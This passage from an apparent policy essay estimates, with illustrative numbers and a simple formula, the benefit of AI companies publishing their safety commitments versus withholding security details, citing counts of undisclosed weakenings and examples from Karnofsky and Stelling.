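The company that withholds its security details loses an eighth of the catches, matching the one dispute in eight that would have disappeared. It still does better than the company that publishes everything, because it avoids most of the cost. If the chance that notice changes conduct were 1% instead of 5%, the benefits would fall to 4 for publishing everything and 3.5 for withholding security details, and secrecy would be better than either. Publishing everything breaks even at 3.75%, and withholding security details breaks even at about 1.4%.

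Zhu's count provides some real evidence about the chance that a weakening is noticed. Companies with a published account of their changes fully announced 57 of 187 weakenings and at least mentioned 126, so a careful reader of those accounts could have learned of between 30% and 67% of them. If the other invented numbers for full publication stayed the same, that range would put the benefit between 15 and about 34 points.

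The chance that notice changes conduct is far less certain. None of the eight disputes led to a reversal or a delay, so the best guess from the record is zero. But even if the true chance were 31%, eight independent disputes would produce no reversals or delays about one time in twenty. A range from zero to 31% would put the benefit between zero and 124 points. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because these disputes are neither independent nor a random sample.

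The harm avoided is also hard to estimate, and it varies enormously between a modest coding model and a stolen set of weights, though outsiders can at least rank cases by what each model can do. But they have no example of criticism reversing a decision, so they can't tell whether the chance of that is small or zero. If it is zero, there is no benefit, however serious the harm.

The formula counts only promises that a company has already weakened, so it leaves out those a company kept because they were published. Karnofsky describes Anthropic staff objecting to looser filters because the company would have to explain them in public. A weakening prevented this way would leave no dispute to count. If such reluctance prevented one in twenty proposed weakenings, it would be worth 50 points per proposal, more than twice the benefit of catching weakenings afterwards.

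The formula also omits what companies learn from each other. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one developer commits to a safety measure, others find it harder to argue that the measure is impractical. Competitors can copy a published rule even if no critic ever catches anyone breaking it.
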